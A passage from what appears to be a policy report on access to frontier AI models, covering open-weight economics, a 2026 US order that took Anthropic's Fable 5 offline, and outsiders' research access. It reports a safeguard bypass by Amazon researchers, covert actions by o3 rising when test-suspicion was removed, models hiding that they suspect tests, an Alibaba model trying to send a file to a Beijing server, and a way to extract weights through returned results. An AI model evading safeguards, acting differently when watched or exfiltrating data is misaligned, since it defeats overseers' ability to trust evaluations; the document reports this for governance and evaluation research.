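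Two other Chinese companies raised prices without restricting their licences. DeepSeek kept the permissive MIT licence for V4-Pro while sharply raising the price of its own hosted service. Z.ai (Zhipu) raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026 and, according to Huxiu, usage grew by 400%. Many customers evidently pay the original developer even when they could get the weights for free. The 60% loss of sales in the example may therefore be too high for these firms, at least while computing power is scarce.

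### Alibaba's return to hosting

Alibaba is the hardest case for the simple rule. It sells cloud computing, and for years it behaved like the cloud firm in the example. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by January 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who used the free models on their own machines would also need cloud computing for their finished products.

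Yet in September 2025 Alibaba offered its flagship, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service, and it did the same with its flagships over the next six months. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed this to a need for revenue, since Chinese laboratories have far less investment to draw on than American ones. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, expected Chinese laboratories to mix open and closed models rather than abandon open ones.

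Thorbecke's forecast has held up better so far. In August 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights a week later, under a licence under which large hosts need a separate agreement. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, though it promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

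Alibaba cut its price by a quarter and stopped publishing its flagship model, contrary to the simple rule, under which a lower price leads the cloud firm in the example to publish. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba charged customers outside China $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max. It charges $1.50 and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

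Alibaba may be earning as much per token as before, despite the lower price, if Qwen4-Max is cheaper to run. It may also have withheld the weights because it thought rival clouds would gain most from them, since few customers can run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters themselves. A small free model can still introduce developers to Qwen. Safety may have played some part too. In October the AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test, and Alibaba stressed new safety training when it launched Qwen4-Max. These explanations are inferences, but the one about rival clouds fits Alibaba's whole pattern of closed flagships and open small models.

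### Incentives that could narrow access

Scarce computing power led Moonshot to publish its weights, but it could reduce access to the models of a firm that won't release its own. Such a firm has to ration its service by raising prices, closing sign-ups or serving its largest customers first. Small companies and researchers would probably lose access before big businesses did, however carefully they used the model.

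A developer may also earn more by keeping its best model for its own products. *Up the Stack* argues that laboratories are unlikely to make lasting profits by selling tokens, and will do better by selling finished products and making it costly for business customers to leave. Alibaba already offers Qwen4-Max in its own office and coding apps and through its API. If a laboratory closed the API and kept the apps, it would have fewer kinds of misuse to watch for. It would also shut out start-ups that compete with those apps, and could call this a safety measure.

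Fear of copying also gives laboratories a reason to withhold their best models. Competitors can use the answers a laboratory sells to train their own models, a technique called distillation. If the laboratory can't reliably detect this, it might sell only its second-best model, or hold back the best one until a successor is ready. No leading laboratory is known to have done this purely to prevent copying, but the incentive grows as the copies get better.

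The effect of liability depends on whom the courts hold responsible. A host keeps records and can close accounts, so a court might expect it to have prevented an attack. If so, hosts would have reason to turn away customers in risky fields unless they could vet them. A court might instead blame a developer for publishing weights it knew it could never recall, which would discourage publication. Large companies could bear strict duties of either kind more easily than small ones. Azoulay and colleagues similarly thought that safety rules could strengthen the firms already in the lead.

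Investors are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, too recently to show any effect on its release decisions. Two Chinese developers that listed earlier made different licensing choices from each other. MiniMax banned commercial use of M2.7, then allowed it for M3 with a $20 million revenue threshold, while Z.ai kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Withholding a model leaves Anthropic with the cost of training it but without the sales to match, so its shareholders may want shorter delays and fewer blocked requests. They would also suffer if a model they had hurried to market caused a disaster. A limited release to paying partners could satisfy both concerns for a while, because Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at about eight times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3. Shareholders who liked that price might want the model to stay exclusive for longer than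 defenders need.

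## Who decides who gets access?

Anthropic's shareholders can press the company to sell a model sooner or keep it exclusive for longer, but a hospital that wants the model can only apply. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and an organisation it left out had no public body to appeal to. Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access gives power to AI developers, who may not have to justify their decisions to anyone and may use that power badly, especially if they make money from selling access.

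Shevlane replied that publishing a model doesn't give the public power over it either, and may mostly help people who are already powerful.

### What a download gives its owner

The first reply uses the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. People have a freedom to do something if they have no duty not to do it. They have a power if they can change what others are allowed or obliged to do. For example, a driver has the freedom to use a road, while the city council has the power to set its speed limit. Giving everyone a car would give them all the same freedom, but it would not give them a say over the speed limit.

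Shevlane distinguished two meanings of "democratising" AI. It can mean that many people can use the technology, or that they decide together how developers build and deploy it. Publishing a model's weights achieves the first but can undermine the second, because a community can't easily enforce its rules on private copies. For example, a woman who downloads an image generator can use it as she likes, but she can't stop a neighbour from using his copy to make sexualised images of her.

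This is a good answer to the claim that open release spreads control, but it leaves out what Hohfeld called "immunity", which means being beyond the reach of someone else's power. People who have downloaded a model have a practical version of immunity, since the developer can't take the model away from them. The reply also doesn't show that hosting is more democratic. Hosting creates a power to set rules for all users and gives it to a company. Shevlane accepted that the public would share in that power only if outside institutions governed how the company used it.

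Shevlane illustrated the second reply with a crude analogy to handcuffs. When handcuffs become widely available, they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to make arrests. Similarly, an employer can use AI to monitor staff, but an employee can't use the same system to monitor the employer. The argument works for tools that are useful only to people with authority, data or money. It works less well for hacking, where the tool itself provides much of the power. A criminal with a few hundred dollars can now run a campaign against large institutions. Restricting access doesn't necessarily favour the weak either, since the first partners in Project Glasswing included some of the world's richest companies.

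### Outside rules and a shared hub

Shevlane's remedy was to put developers' decisions under outside rules. Governments already forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, and could similarly forbid developers from helping customers break laws on the use of AI. They could go further and set standards for which capabilities developers offer, in what form and to whom. Independent civil society bodies could set these standards instead.

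The shared platform that Shevlane proposed for small laboratories could also take access decisions away from developers. Its experts would apply the same standards to many developers' models and monitor compliance. Applicants would probably get more consistent treatment, but decisions would be even more concentrated, so one bad policy or government order could cut people off from many models at once.

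### The executive order of June 2

In the summer of 2026, the United States tried a form of public control without a hub and largely without public rules. On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

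The government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access can last, so a cooperating developer could wait much longer than 30 days before selling to the public. A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

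Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company that picks partners by how widely people use their software can easily overlook these organisations. A government that cares about them could allocate early access better than a developer would.

A clause in the order rules out mandatory licensing of new models, but it applies only to its own section and leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

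### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on June 12, three days after Fable 5's public launch. The company would need a licence to provide Fable 5, or its less restricted version Mythos 5, to any other country or "foreign person", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

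Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version of events, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls.

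Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's later tests, which found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable did nothing to keep this particular ability from China.

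Anthropic badly wanted its product back, so its tests alone wouldn't settle the matter, but some outside experts agreed with it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed for defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions that nearly 150 security leaders signed. Experts feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese hackers kept theirs.

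The government's position is stronger if officials saw the bypass as a warning about the safeguards, regardless of the flaws it had turned up. Since only filters separate Fable from Mythos, someone who finds a small gap in them may later find a bigger one. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had stayed within that margin. The public couldn't judge who was right, because the government disclosed no specific threat.

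### The partial return and the request to OpenAI

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Mythos 5 probably came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

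Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned the next day, but its new filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to major new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, pointed out that the two sides had negotiated privately, which left the next company with no clear guidance.

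Two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part.

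OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and that it shouldn't become the long-term default. The company complied because it thought doing so was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch, as Adam Conner recounts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

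### A developer's off switch is also a government's

To take Fable offline, the government needed only to put enough legal pressure on Anthropic, which could already cut off every customer within hours. Shevlane had noted that structured access gives control to the developer "or those regulating the developer". Shevlane also hoped that developers would deny their models to governments bent on political repression. A company can refuse a foreign government, but it will find it much harder to refuse its own.

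Better identity checks would let the government use this power more precisely. The June order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, and that damage at home gave the government a reason to settle. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have cut off only the foreigners. Future orders might then do less damage at home, and officials might issue them more quickly.

It is uncertain whether the law allowed the order. Export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the model's weights fitted these rules best. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would affect only some of Anthropic's employees. To restrict customers' access, Commerce had to treat using the model as an export.

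Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", because a user gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model from enough of its answers, but the same rules allow companies to give foreigners in the United States a compiled program, even though an engineer may be able to reconstruct its source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

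An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The rules exempt software that its maker has distributed widely. The exemption seems to fit free downloads better than a paid service, so users of open-weight models may have some legal as well as practical protection.

### The unpublished framework

The administration had finished the voluntary framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed a handful of technology firms and told them the framework would stay private. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms outside the meeting may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

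In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy was behind the suit. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes how companies were meanwhile competing to become trusted partners without knowing how the programme worked.

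There is a good case for giving a government some authority over access. A developer judging its own model's safety has revenue at stake, and a cyberattack that uses the model may harm people who were never its customers. Officials may also have intelligence about foreign hackers that no company has. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the later government review of the company's Astra model "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

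Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepted that another administration might have acted against Mythos too, but objected that the president had gained the equivalent of a licensing system without a statute and almost entirely in secret. Conner said the administration could give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner offered these as possibilities and had no evidence that either had happened.

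Still, the government's dealings with Anthropic give some reason for suspicion. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The administration also has critics beyond the left, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who also called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

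Officials have done little to dispel this impression. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law didn't require them to. He added, S&P Global (2026) reported, that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in Trump's order. A firm that hears this is unlikely to regard the framework as voluntary.

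Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass them. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could protect those details and still publish its definitions and criteria. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same models.

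### Exclusion by country

Anthropic was excluding customers by country long before the June order. In September 2025 it extended its ban on users in China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. It argued that governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services. Without the rule, a Chinese firm could buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the rule excludes companies because of who owns them, regardless of how they behave.

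The government's order was much broader. The Harvard Law Review essay pointed out that Commerce had cited a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries. The order nevertheless cut off everyone who wasn't a US citizen or lawful resident, whether a British hospital or a Chinese intelligence service.

The order angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Sakana, a Japanese competitor, took the opportunity to advertise its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers abroad to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Lawfare reported both and predicted the loss of trust would be hard to repair.

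Switching to a model hosted in Japan only changes which government can turn it off. Downloading a model removes that risk, but only for the version downloaded. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a European ministry that builds its services on Kimi would depend on Moonshot, and on Beijing, for the next version. Many foreign customers may still prefer this to a hosted model that Washington can switch off overnight. If enough of them do, orders like the one in June will put more of the world's AI use beyond any host's controls.

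### Proposals for public rules

Most critics of the June order want clearer rules for government intervention, and few oppose all intervention. Their proposals differ mainly in who would decide and what would limit the decision.

| Proposal | Who decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2 order | The NSA director decides which models count; developers and officials choose partners | Voluntary on paper; classified threshold |
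| Shevlane's hub | Experts at a shared platform | The same standards for every developer |
| Atlantic Council | CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, reviews models; the export-control bureau acts only on its written findings | Public criteria; notice to Congress within 48 hours; orders expire after 30 days unless renewed |
| Conner | The executive branch, temporarily | Public disclosure, court review, possibly a vote of Congress to overrule |
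| Anthropic | The government, under a statute | A transparent process based on technical facts |

The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so the Atlantic Council's 30-day limit wouldn't have ended them any sooner. Its requirement for a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" would have mattered more, because a narrow bypass with no known misuse probably wouldn't have met it. But that standard may be too strict. If testers found a jailbreak that unlocked all of a model's hacking abilities, the government couldn't impose controls until someone was doing damage with it.

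A severity scale for jailbreaks could set a better threshold. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if weaker models could do the same. Companies that sell models shouldn't have the final say on the scale, but a regulator could adopt and adjust it.

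CAISI would judge more openly than an intelligence agency, but it is hardly independent of the White House. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials told it in June to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 still came out in September. The Atlantic Council acknowledged that the centre is underfunded and has no confirmed director.

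Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wanted remedies in proportion to the problem. In June, for example, the government could have asked Anthropic to send every security question to an older model until the company had fixed the filter, and left the rest of Fable running. These limits on formal orders might not have applied to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back after an informal request. A law would also have to make officials disclose such requests, or they could avoid its safeguards by asking informally.

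Regulators could also run the access tiers themselves, as one way to carry out Shevlane's suggestion that governments set standards for who gets which capabilities. A law might entitle any licensed water company to every large developer's defensive tier, and let it appeal if the developer refused. That would address the complaint about private power more directly than rules for emergencies, because it would cover ordinary decisions about customers. But the regulator would have to work quickly. If open-weight models catch up in hacking after about six months, taking three months to approve an applicant would use up half the head start. A hospital in another country would also have no more say over an American regulator's decisions than it has over Anthropic's.

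## Can outsiders study a model they cannot download?

A company or regulator deciding who may use a model needs to know how the model behaves. Much of the evidence comes from the developer, which earns money from the model. Outside researchers can check the developer's findings, but if the model is hosted, they can study only what the developer lets them see.

### What each kind of access can show

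Anyone with an account can send prompts to a hosted model and study its answers, which researchers call black-box access. To test whether a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tailors its opinions to please the user, a researcher can ask it the same question thousands of times, sometimes posing as a conservative and sometimes as a liberal. If the answers differ, the model is probably sycophantic, but even if they don't, it may still tailor its opinions in situations the researcher didn't try.

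Other questions require looking inside the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Gradients measure how much a result would change if one of the numbers behind it changed slightly. Checkpoints are copies of the model the developer saved at earlier stages of training.

| What the researcher can use | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Does the model give conservatives and liberals different answers? |
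| Activations | Do the model's internal numbers reveal which side the user is on? |
| Gradients | Which small change to a prompt does most to make the model flatter the user? |
| Weights | Does the flattery stop if the researcher deletes part of the model? |
| Earlier checkpoints | At what stage of training did the flattery begin? |
| A version without safeguards | Could the model write a working exploit if it didn't refuse? |

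The sycophancy example comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that a classifier's failure to identify the user's politics from the model's activations is stronger evidence against sycophancy than any set of sample answers. It still isn't proof, because the classifier may be too simple to find the pattern. If the classifier succeeds, the model still may not be sycophantic, because its activations may encode the user's politics without affecting its answers.

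### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box tests are not enough. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. When a hosted model refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model or a separate filter stopped it. A model's explanations of its decisions are often inaccurate. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have documents, including details of the training data and the results of in-house tests.

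*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access lets auditors run the same test on models with very different designs and measure how a system would behave in practice, and it carries less risk of leaks than deeper access would. These advantages don't contradict Casper's argument, because the paper treats black-box access as a minimum and doesn't rule out deeper access.

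The last advantage has weakened as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which ordinary customers can't do. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

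Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either. Claude Mythos Preview wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, but Anthropic's analysis of its activations found signs that it suspected this 6.5% of the time. An outsider who had only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. The figures come from Anthropic, not from Apollo Research, which tests models for the leading laboratories and so has an interest in wider access.

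### What researchers asked for in 2023

Limited access had already affected which projects researchers took on. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from company laboratories, 26 studied models the laboratory could use internally. Only one of the 18 academic papers studied such models. None of the 44 papers on alignment or on models' inner workings relied on an API alone.

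Several academics said they had dropped projects or made them less ambitious. Others couldn't interpret their results. One author attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training.

Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" with five additions to the commercial kind:

- information about the model's size, training data and fine-tuning
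- the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and control over how it picks one
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of how the developer carries it out
- families of related models, for example in several sizes

They wanted the most sensitive features to go only to trusted researchers, perhaps with an independent board to judge applications.

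Developers have provided some of the items on this list, mostly to a few chosen evaluators. Some have offered token probabilities, sampling controls and fine-tuning on customers' own data. Developers have been much less willing to describe their training data or to let anyone examine activations.

### Three levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define that term precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels and matched each to one of the standards the Code mentions.

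| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Model | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, filters that testers can switch off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct tests of the filters |
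| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about in-house tests, performance of filters | Detailed test methods, settings for tools | Breakdown of training data, full test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggested AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the tests. They thought developers could already provide AL2. The match with the Code is their interpretation, and they warned that following "best practice" might not be enough to comply.

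The levels also partly reflect what companies were known to provide. This makes them realistic, but it lets developers influence the standard, because "best practice" could decline if they all provided less. The 20 business days are a firmer requirement because the Code itself specifies that number.

### What evaluators received

Some evaluators have received AL1 or better access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes AL2 access when the institutes tested safety classifiers, telling them about known weaknesses and showing them the scores the classifiers assigned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

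METR has also seen non-public documents. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal materials and written answers to its questions, and let it interview key employees. METR also received an unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In the four-company exercise, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control over the conclusions, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

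Time has been much scarcer. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and that its author, miclchen, spot-checked.

| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release |
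| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only METR's access to GPT-5 came to about 20 business days. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo Research received a version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, twelve days before the model's launch. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without it.

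A developer can therefore meet the AL2 standard for access to its filters but fall short of the AL1 standard for time. AL3 includes white-box access, meaning full access to a model's internals. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a closed model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, attributes developers' refusal to grant this access to their fear of exposing trade secrets.

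### Sending the experiment to the model

Researchers can examine a model's internals without having its weights if they send their code to the host. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, already works this way. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The researcher writes a short program with the prompt "The truth is the" and an instruction to set three of the model's neurons to a high value.
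2. Software called NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF's servers, which have already loaded the model, carry out these operations in between the model's own calculations.
4. The servers return only the results the researcher asked to save. The change makes the model complete the sentence with a word like "lie".

The researcher can also read activations, calculate gradients and train small additions to the model. Many people can share one loaded copy because their changes are temporary. Shared access is useful even for open-weight models, which can be too large for a university to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on models' inner workings and found that, since February 2023, about 61% had studied models that scored below 40% on a widely used test of knowledge.

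NDIF has no access to proprietary models such as GPT or Claude. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and offers checkpoints on request. A company could run the software NDIF uses on its own servers, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encouraged companies to do so.

The returned results could still reveal the model's weights. In a simple layer, the model multiplies a list of incoming numbers by a table of weights. If a researcher can choose the incoming numbers, setting the first to one and the rest to zero returns the first column of the table. For a layer with 10,000 incoming and 10,000 outgoing numbers, 10,000 such experiments would reveal all 100 million weights.

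*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposed limiting how much data leaves the servers. If each account could download 100 megabytes a day, one account would need about 27 years to copy a model with a trillion weights of one byte each. But the layer in the example would fit within a single day's allowance, and information about the model's size or design would take up almost no space. Charnock and colleagues noted that outsiders can work out some design details from token probabilities alone, so a host would also have to restrict which results it returns. Casper and colleagues suggested a process for settling disputes about particular requests, as well as inspections on the developer's premises like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear sites.

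Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) focuses on this need for secrecy on both sides. Confidential computing offers a solution, since both sides can load their files into a protected area that neither can read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out a procedure in which each side reviews and approves the code before it runs.

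In August 2026, Google allowed a double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google, describes how the pilot tested the model on confidential benchmarks. This method protects the questions, but it is still a black-box test.

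Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, read the activations of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, inside a protected area. Encryption made this work 33% to 38% slower. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) attributes most of the slowdown to the way current research tools run the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company supplied the platform. A slowdown of that size is tolerable for an audit, so the cost of computing is a weak reason for developers to refuse. They have better reason to worry about leaks, because nobody has yet tested the protections around a leading closed model's activations against a determined thief.

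### Terms of use, closed accounts and retired models

A researcher who tests whether a model will help with malware sends it the same requests a criminal would. The host's monitoring may flag the tests, and the researcher may lose the account halfway through a study. A rule against training on a model's answers, meant to stop distillation, could also block research into how well distillation works.

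Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) called on developers to adopt "safe harbour" policies and to hear researchers' appeals quickly. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do good-faith research within stated rules. It should protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, because they can't finish the work without access to the model. A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor, so full protection would need a change in the law.

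Attackers could also claim to be researchers. Developers could reduce this risk by asking researchers to register their tests in advance, avoid other users' data, and report flaws privately before publishing them. NTIA, a US government agency, supported vetting researchers and monitoring what they do with sensitive access. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet security professionals for their less restricted tiers, but those programmes help only people the companies approve, while a safe harbour would also protect critics they would have turned down.

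Retired models are a simpler problem. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) noted that researchers benefit from studying older models, which developers often make unavailable. Researchers then cannot repeat earlier experiments or check whether a new model is safer than the last. A developer could keep a few machines running for researchers, or give the weights to a trusted neutral host, a role Bau imagined for services like NDIF. Either option would cost money and leave another copy of the weights to guard.

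The hardest obstacle to remove is that developers choose who examines their models. In May 2026, RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* described outside access as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. An evaluator that relies on a developer for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 shows that evaluators can still resist, but it didn't get Apollo more time. Mozilla wanted policymakers to create a programme with an independent mediator, so that researchers wouldn't have to apply to the company they plan to criticise.

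### Research that still needs open weights

Even with a generous research API, some studies would still require open-weight models. To test whether a safeguard survives tampering, researchers have to attack it in every way a thief might, including ways a host would block. TAR and SEAM were tested this way. Researchers studying how an ability develops need checkpoints and often the training data, which most open-weight releases also leave out. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to find out what filtering the data does. Open weights also suit people with no reputation or institution behind them, who would probably be the last to get vetted access.

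Open models are a better substitute for closed ones than they were in 2023, when some of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees found them too weak to show the behaviour they wanted to study. Open models now generally lag by about four months, so this is a problem mainly for research on the newest abilities. Some findings also carry over to closed models. For example, strings of characters that broke open-weight models' safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. But a researcher who wants to know whether Claude behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested has to study Claude, because the activations of Kimi or GLM can't settle the question.
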